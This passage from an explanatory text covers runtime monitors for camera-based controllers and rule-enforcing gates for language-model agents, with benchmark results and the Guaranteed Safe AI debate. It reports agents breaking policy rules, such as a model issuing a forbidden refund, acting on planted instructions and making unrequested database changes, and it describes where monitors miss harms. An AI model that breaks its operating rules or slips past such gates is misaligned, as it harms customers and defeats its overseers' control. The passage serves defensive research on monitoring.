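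Ψ may refer only to the system's own state, its sensor readings and its commands, and a monitor must be able to evaluate it quickly. Ψ should fail well before Φ does, so the system has time to react. It should also be as weak as possible, because an unnecessarily strong assumption raises alarms in surroundings the system could handle. The last two aims conflict, because more warning time usually requires a stronger assumption.

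The requirement Φ may also need rewriting, because "never hit any object" covers objects that the sensors cannot detect. Seshia limits the requirement to detectable objects over the next few seconds, which is legitimate only if the narrower requirement still implies the original one for that period.

In Seshia's example, a car travels at 20 metres per second past a line of slower cars in the next lane, any of which might pull out. Seshia assumes that the car's laser scanner measures their positions and speeds perfectly. The car drives straight on and brakes if something moves into its path. He concludes that it avoids a collision if the nearest car moves sideways at less than 1 metre per second and the next one at less than 0.5. The others are beyond the 40-metre braking distance, so no limit applies to them yet. The car checks these limits again every few milliseconds and switches to a more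 cautious mode if either fails.

Seshia calls this derivation tedious, and it is also easy to get wrong. He allows 2 seconds for the stop, but a car that slows steadily from 20 metres per second over 40 metres needs 4 seconds. The longer stop gives the other cars more time to drift across, so the limits should probably be lower.

Algorithms can derive such assumptions for simple cases. In one case, a car on a road divided into squares has to keep another car in view. The algorithm produces a controller and an assumption that fails early enough for the human driver to take over. The automaton that Păsăreanu and colleagues computed for TaxiNet's estimates is also a weakest assumption that a monitor can check. In 2021, Seshia and colleagues still described progress on largely unknown surroundings as very preliminary.

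### Learning the operating conditions from simulation

If nobody can derive the assumption, a program can learn it from examples of success and failure. The result is a monitor for the *operational design domain*, the conditions under which a system is claimed to work. Seshia and colleagues built one for TaxiNet in three steps:

1. They ran 500 simulations with different weather, times of day and starting positions. The plane had to come within 2.5 metres of the centre line in 10 seconds and stay there.
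2. They cut the recordings into short segments and labelled each by what happened afterwards. A segment counted as safe if the plane met a smoothed version of the requirement, which had to hold in at least 8 of 10 time steps. Those 10 steps began 5 steps after the segment, to leave time for a takeover.
3. An algorithm fitted a decision tree, a flowchart of simple questions, that predicts the label from conditions the plane can measure reliably. The team left out the camera images and the network's estimates, which could be wrong just when the monitor is needed.

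The first monitor used only the weather, the time and the starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the plane's shadow causes the network to make errors. But the plane left the runway in many simulations near the 1,000-foot markers, where skid marks hide the centre line. The monitor missed these failures because its inputs did not include skid marks.

The second monitor also received the last 10 time steps of skid-mark data. After the plane had spent 10 steps on skid marks, the monitor handed control to a simple program standing in for a human pilot, which steered the plane back to the centre. TaxiNet took over again once the plane left the marks.

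The team weighted the training so that the monitor raised more false alarms but missed fewer cases in which the plane left the runway. They give example runs instead of error rates, so it is hard to judge how often a pilot would have to take over needlessly. The monitor also has to generalise far beyond the 500 simulations in its data, because even a coarse division of the conditions gives 6,144 combinations.

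Another choice is what to count as a failure. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, trained a monitor for a taxiing aircraft on images that lead the whole system to fail, and paired it with a fallback controller. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) explains that they didn't just look for large errors in TaxiNet's estimates because the rest of the system often absorbed such errors, making them a poor guide to whether the plane would leave the runway. Disagreement among several networks was also an unreliable guide. The monitor also learned that some images that lead to failure by day are harmless at night, because the lights along the centre line help TaxiNet.

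### Error bounds from conformal prediction

The monitors described so far give a yes-or-no answer. *Conformal prediction* instead uses a record of past errors to bound the next one. Suppose engineers compare the braking car's distance estimates with the true distances in 99 test pictures and sort the errors by size. For a target of 5% for the chance that the next error exceeds the bound, they use the 95th smallest error as the bound.

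If the new picture and the 99 old ones come from the same source in no particular order, the new picture's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It exceeds the 95th smallest old error only if it takes one of the last five places, which has a probability of 5%. In general, with n old errors and a target α, the bound is the old error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The calculation works for any network, but a bad network gets a wide bound.

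If the bound is 2 metres and the network estimates 29 metres, the monitor uses 27 metres, the closest the obstacle may be. At 20 metres per second, the fallback in the earlier Simplex example would then take over, because 27 metres is below the limit of 27.77 metres.

The 5% failure rate is an average over possible sets of test pictures. With 99 independent errors, there is about a 5% chance that the bound fails on more than 9% of new pictures. The rate also applies to each picture separately, so with a camera that takes 20 pictures a second, the error would exceed the bound about once a second on average. To cover a whole drive, engineers can record 99 drives, take the largest error in each, and use the 95th smallest of these as the bound. Lower failure rates need more data, and a target of one in a million requires at least 999,999 recorded drives.

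A predictive monitor applies the same rule to forecasts. Suppose a program predicts the gap to the obstacle two seconds ahead, and its past errors give a bound of 2 metres on the prediction error. If the car must keep more than 5 metres away, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the predicted gap is 7 metres or less.

### Why the bound can fail in a closed loop

The count works only if the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Errors on independent pictures taken under constant conditions are exchangeable. Errors on successive pictures from one drive usually aren't, since they tend to come in runs. Using whole drives as the unit avoids this problem, but it doesn't help when conditions change, such as when there is fog on a route recorded in sunshine.

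The monitor can also break the assumption. If it makes the car brake earlier than in the recorded drives, the car gets different pictures, and the errors from those drives may no longer be representative. Engineers can record new drives with the monitor on, but as Wan and colleagues note, conformal-style guarantees hold only for one closed loop, so a new controller needs new recordings.

A monitor can cope with changing conditions by adjusting the bound during the drive. Suppose it raises the bound by 9.5 centimetres after every miss and lowers it by 0.5 centimetres after every success. After n readings with M misses, the bound has changed by 10 × (M − 0.05n) centimetres. If no error exceeds 3 metres, the bound stays between about 0 and 3.1 metres, so M can differ from 5% of n by at most 31. Whatever the weather, between about 4.5% and 5.5% of the readings are misses over five minutes at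 20 readings a second.

But those misses may occur in a row. When the car enters fog, there could be 30 before the bound is wide enough, and a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 30 metres in that time. The monitor also needs the true value after each reading. This is available for a forecast, which the car can compare with later measurements, but not for a camera estimate that nothing else can check.

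Another option is to use different bounds for different situations. Zheng and colleagues (2026) recommend including such state-dependent bounds in the contract between a perception network and the rest of the system. The contract would also list the operating conditions and changes in the data that the bounds allow for, and the network's interface would report "unknown" when they fail. By 2025, engineers had flight-tested a monitor that checks the operating conditions of an air taxi camera used to look for people on the ground during landing. These proposals and demonstrations leave open how often such monitors miss a dangerous change in everyday use.

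### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also look for *out-of-distribution* inputs, which are pictures that differ from the training data. *ASSURANCE MONITORING IN LEARNING ENABLED CYBER PHYSICAL SYSTEMS* describes a method that trains a second network to compress each picture and reconstruct it. The network reconstructs unfamiliar pictures less accurately than familiar ones, so the reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar a picture is.

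Conformal prediction turns this error into a *p-value*, roughly the share of familiar pictures that are at least as strange. If a new picture is stranger than all 99 test pictures, its p-value is 1 in 100. One in a hundred familiar pictures also gets a p-value that low, which means one every five seconds at 20 pictures a second, so a single strange picture is weak evidence.

The method therefore accumulates evidence with a *martingale*, a running score whose expected value stays constant while nothing has changed. A simple version starts the score at 1 and multiplies it by 1/(2√p) for each picture, where p is the picture's p-value. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, so three in a row raise it to 125. If the p-values of familiar pictures are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, by the same argument that bounded the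 risk for random systems. Successive camera pictures are not independent, however, so a rare but harmless shadow that stays in view could trigger the alarm.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) recommends judging monitors by how many wrong predictions they reject, rather than by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures could miss errors and reject correct predictions, because a network can be wrong about a familiar picture and right about an unfamiliar one. In the paper's experiments, very good scores at detecting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and they did not identify the monitor that caught the most errors. The TaxiNet results suggest going further and counting failures of the whole system, since many wrong predictions do no harm.

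### When the monitor is itself unverified

One objection to learned monitors is that they have not been verified either. Seshia and colleagues accept that their monitors lack the hard guarantees of monitors written from a specification. With enough simulated data, learning theory can show that a monitor is probably right on most runs, but only if the real runs resemble the simulated ones. Seshia and colleagues also argue that a monitor guaranteed never to miss a failure would usually raise so many alarms that people would ignore it.

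Their main reply is that a monitor can be much easier to check than the network it watches. A person can read a small decision tree and notice that it never tests for skid marks, but cannot find such a gap by reading TaxiNet's weights. Engineers can also run the monitor with the simulated system, search for failures it misses, and use them to improve it. A tree with more inputs may miss fewer failures, but it is harder to understand.

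Combining several monitors can reduce errors too. In a chapter of *Runtime Verification* (2023), Torfah, Joshi and colleagues derive a bound on the estimated error of such a group that falls exponentially with the number of monitors. For example, if three monitors are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But three monitors without skid-mark data would all miss the same failures, so voting would not help.

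These replies justify using a learned monitor as an extra safeguard, but they don't justify using its success rate to calculate how safe the system will be after the network changes. Suppose a network fails in 1,000 of a million runs and the monitor catches 900 of those failures. If retraining fixes exactly those 900, the remaining 100 failures per million runs will all go uncaught. Engineers who assumed that the monitor still catches 90% would expect only 10. ModelPlex avoids this problem because its conditions come from a model of the machine and not from the network's past failures, but it needs a physical model that nobody has for a camera image.

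## Language-model agents and the dispute over guaranteed safety

Researchers have begun to put runtime guards around *language-model agents*, programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools. A tool may look up an order, send an email, run code or move a robot's arm. The model proposes a call, ordinary software executes it and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next call.

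A natural place for a gate is between an agent's proposed tool call and its execution. As in Simplex, the gate doesn't depend on how the unverified part works. It can enforce any rule that only a tool call can break. If the gate applies a fixed rule, retries don't add to the risk, whereas they do with an error-prone monitor.

Other parts of the argument don't apply to language-model agents. The braking car had equations of motion, but nobody has equations for what happens after an agent emails a customer. Many tool calls are irreversible. The fallback is often just a refusal, which isn't always safe. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's flight to book another, and the gate then blocks the new booking because the fare breaks a rule. The customer is left without a flight, even though every action the gate allowed followed the rules.

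### One rule as an automaton

A gate can enforce the rule "never send a file before the user has approved it" with an *automaton*, a machine that has a finite number of states and may change state at each event. The gate keeps one automaton per file, and every file starts as unapproved.

| State of the file | User approves it | Agent edits it | Agent tries to send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved | Becomes approved | Stays unapproved | Gate refuses |
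| Approved | Stays approved | Becomes unapproved | Gate allows it, and the file becomes unapproved |

Suppose the agent writes a report and tries to send it. The gate blocks the send, so the agent asks the user, who approves. The agent then corrects a typo and tries again, and the gate blocks the send again because the edit cancelled the approval. The English sentence doesn't specify whether an edit should cancel an approval, or whether one approval covers two sends, so whoever writes the automaton has to decide.

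*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) expresses a similar rule in temporal logic, requiring approval before every destructive action. The monitor passed a recorded run that contained a database search, a read, a confirmation and a deletion, and flagged another that exported data without approval.

They applied five such rules to recorded runs from existing benchmarks. The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 attacks in one collection and 70.1% of the successful attacks in another, AgentDojo, but also 29.3% of AgentDojo's 123 harmless runs. AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so the rules treated every payment as unapproved and flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs in its banking tasks. A better monitor would not have helped, since four monitoring programs, one of them formally verified, flagged exactly the same attacks in the first collection.

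### Rules for code, robots and cars

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, a condition to check, and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop, run a fixed action, or have the model reconsider.

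One test used a simulated household robot whose plans came from a language model. One rule let the robot pour water only onto things listed as safe to get wet, such as a houseplant, so it would block the last step of a plan to fill a mug and pour it onto a laptop. Without rules, the robot carried out between 0% and 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

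In another test, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky requests. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of those harmless. Checking the rules took a few milliseconds, while the agent's task took 25 seconds on average.

Rules that govern an agent's tool calls can miss what a program does after a call starts it. *ActPlane* (2026) moves enforcement into the operating system. It detected 77.2% of violations in its own benchmark, compared with 34–40% for three other methods.

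### Checking sequences and whole plans

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks each call against everything the agent has done so far. Agent-C translates the rules and the run into logic, and a solver determines whether the run, with the new call added, could still continue without breaking a rule. If not, the model has to generate a different call.

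Under one rule, a refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card. A customer in the test insisted on a PayPal refund for an order paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund, although its instructions contained the rule. Agent-C compared the request with the order record and blocked it.

The tests used simulated customers of a shop and an airline. On ordinary airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed all the rules in 70% of runs without Agent-C and 100% with it, but the share of tasks it completed without breaking a rule rose only from 42.0% to 43.5%. In the shop, that share rose from 76.5% to 80.5%. Smaller models gained more. For Qwen3-32B, the share in the shop rose from 25.5% to 53.3%, though the average running time across all ordinary tasks also rose, from 333 to 480 seconds.

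The solver uses the rules but can't predict what the tools will return, so it can't prevent the stranded customer. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, address this problem by having the model write a complete plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a flowchart with conditions on its branches. An automated program verifier, Dafny, then tries to prove three things about every path:

- each call meets the tool's stated requirements,
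- the plan never gets stuck, and
- the plan follows all the policy rules.

In one example, a plan to cancel a reservation checks whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours but not whether any flight has already departed. The verifier rejects the plan, and the model has to repair it. The proof assumes that the tools behave as described.

The agent may still depart from its plan, and some plans fail to verify within eight retries. A monitor therefore checks every call during execution. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the remaining steps of the plan for an alternative.

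He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks and recorded no rule violations. Task success ranged from 9% to 90%. With Claude Opus 4.6, success reached 88.0% on airline tasks and 90.4% on shop tasks, compared with 56.0% and 46.5% for the best alternative. On long tasks with files and documents, it was 18.6%.

Violations persisted with verified plans and stopped only when the monitor was added. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, there were 13 violations with unverified plans, 10 with verified plans, 12 with reusable sub-plans, and none once the monitor was added. Across these four setups, success rose from 44% to 46%, then 50%, then 60%. The experiment didn't test the same monitor without a plan, so it doesn't show how much the plan helps an agent recover from a refusal.

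Plans make it easier to enforce liveness. One rule requires the agent to read a file back at some point after writing it. A gate that only refuses calls can't force the agent to do this, but the verifier can reject any plan that ends without that read. Soteria also checks for unmet obligations when the task ends.

### Policy code with a proof

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) verifies the gate's own code. A language model turns a request such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses" into a short Python function and a *contract*, which states what must be true before and after the function runs. A program verifier then tries to prove that the function meets its contract. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

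The proof leaves two steps unverified. A language model wrote the contract, so a person has to check that it matches the request. At run time, a language model reads the agent's output and fills in the function's inputs, such as the recipient's address. If it fills in the wrong address, a correct function gives the wrong answer, just as a correct braking controller fails when the camera network gives it the wrong distance.

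On a benchmark of attacks against agents that used Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard reduced the attackers' success rate from 51.9% to 0% and raised the share of tasks completed from 42.1% to 63.3%. But when Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attackers' success rate fell to 0% before they added the proof step. A language model that judged each action also stopped every attack, though the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. These results support the way VeriGuard intervenes, but they provide little evidence that the proof improves security.

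The researchers also compared responses to a violation, again with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Response | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

If the agent is given only an explanation, it can still go ahead. Blocking the action without explaining why stops the attack, but often stops the legitimate task too.

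### Broken rules and harms outside the rules

A result of zero violations can be weaker than it sounds. Kamath and colleagues also ran tests in which customers had forbidden goals, and counted harm only when the agent both broke a rule and achieved the forbidden goal. A gate that enforces every rule therefore has a harm rate of zero by definition. Similarly, He and colleagues measured violations against their own formal specifications, which they corrected and extended while auditing the results. Zero violations shows that the monitor enforces those specifications, but not that the specifications prevent every harm to customers.

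Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used a separate encoding of the policy to score their gate. Among calls that changed the airline's records, the violation rate fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116). In the shop, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent also made far fewer such calls, so the lower rate alone doesn't show that it served customers better, although its task success did rise.

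In their banking tests, the attacks planted instructions in material that the agent read. The gate refused every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 runs the agent sent the money to someone the account holder had paid before. The policy allows payments to previous recipients, so no rule covered this harm. In a travel test, the attack only had to influence the agent's written answer, so there was no tool call to block. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes more generally that executable rules give consistent decisions but don't prove that the policy is complete.

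Comparing the outcome with a known correct answer can reveal such harms. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service conversations and counted how often an agent changed the database when the correct response was to change nothing. This happened in 11.1% of conversations without gates, and adding gates did not significantly reduce the rate. In the runs that Im traced, the gates rejected valid requests because they worked from a summary that left out the order's status and the customer's authentication.

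Gates with better information can be more effective. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested four handwritten checks on tool arguments and database state. Yu and colleagues report that the checks raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. Blocking a wrong change can raise the success rate because the agent may be unable to undo the change later.

Im also found that a language model is a poor judge of these cases. Human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample of 120 conversations, and the main judge model passed at least 10 of them. A simple check caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred, but it requires the correct answer, which a company doesn't have for a live customer.

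### Translating a policy into rules

Someone has to translate the written policy into logic. He et al. took a few hours to do this for each of their three benchmarks, producing 24, 33 and 41 formulas. A language model wrote the first drafts, and the researchers checked them clause by clause.

Yu and colleagues counted the errors in such drafts. A model with 26 billion parameters produced 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the shop, including repeats from five attempts. About 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules could not work as written. For example, the shop's policy requires the customer to be authenticated at the start, but the model wrote a rule that blocked all tools until authentication was complete, including the two that perform it, so no conversation could have continued. A larger model made similar mistakes less often, but one of its rules would still have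 refused every call in the airline domain.

A program can catch these errors by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs, without a theorem prover. It can't check whether a workable rule has the right meaning. For example, a telephone company's policy required checking that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model wrote a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues found this error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests from successful runs.

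Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules and report several semantic errors. One rule, meant to prevent damage from spilled liquids, banned all pouring, even for watering plants. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. The generated rules for self-driving cars prevented a violation in five of eight scenarios, while handwritten rules did so in all eight. For the household robot, the paper gives 95.56% both as the share of dangerous cases stopped and as the *precision*, the share of interventions that were justified. It also gives a recall of 70.96%, which should itself be the share of dangerous cases stopped, so it is unclear how many got through.

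Kamath and colleagues had a better result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policy into rules that were stricter in places than the handwritten ones, but a small model succeeded at its tasks equally often with either set. The result covers only one policy, and its short, concrete clauses probably made it easier to translate than most.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

In these experiments, the rules cover a known set of tools and a short policy. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Seshia and Abate, proposed seeking quantitative safety guarantees for far more capable and autonomous systems. Their framework has three parts:

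- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world,
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable, and
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The first two correspond to the environment E and the specification Φ in any formal analysis, but in this proposal they may have to cover much more. E for the braking car was two equations and a model of the camera, while E for an agent that can write to anyone and run any program would have to include how people and other computers respond.

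Critics doubt that anyone can build such a world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the world, and that the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model in enough detail. A proof that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would need a model of the human body that biologists don't have. Zheng and colleagues, who favour explicit world models for robots and vehicles, acknowledge that the link between observations and symbols is often incomplete in open environments. They want engineers to treat such a model as a boundary for assurance rather than unquestionable truth.

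Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. An airline's cancellation policy can be expressed as formulas, but there is no accepted formula for "do no harm". Kekatos and colleagues exclude rules about the meaning of free text from their method, which leaves out much of what could go wrong with an agent whose main output is text.

Supporters reply that neither the world model nor the specification has to be complete. The world model needs only the effects that matter for a stated harm, and it can account for uncertainty by allowing more behaviors than the real world can produce. The specification can rule out particular disasters without describing everything people value. This is a good answer for a narrow system, such as a program that must never open a network connection, because the proof needs a model of the computer but not of society.

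However, the more a model allows to happen in the world, the more harmless plans the verifier must reject, as with the car in rush-hour traffic. Yu and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in a simulated workplace chat system. Broadening one rule reduced the attacks the agent carried out from 15 in 105 runs to none, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

Another reply is that AI systems could write the world models and specifications, with people reviewing the result. The translation experiments partly support this, since models already produce useful drafts and programs can find many of the errors. But a proof can't show that a specification has the wrong meaning, as with the payment rule. People would have to find such errors by reading or testing the specification. The few hours of work on an airline's policy are a poor basis for estimating the effort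 needed for a power grid or a hospital.

Supporters can also add a monitor that compares the world with the model, as ModelPlex does. But an agent that has already sent an email or deleted records may have no useful fallback action.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to pursue the approach, with Dalrymple as programme director. Its intended applications include balancing electricity grids, where engineers already have equations for the system and numerical limits on how it may operate. Success there would answer the critics for systems of that kind, but it would be much weaker evidence for a general assistant, because it would not show how to model people's responses or define harm in a conversation.
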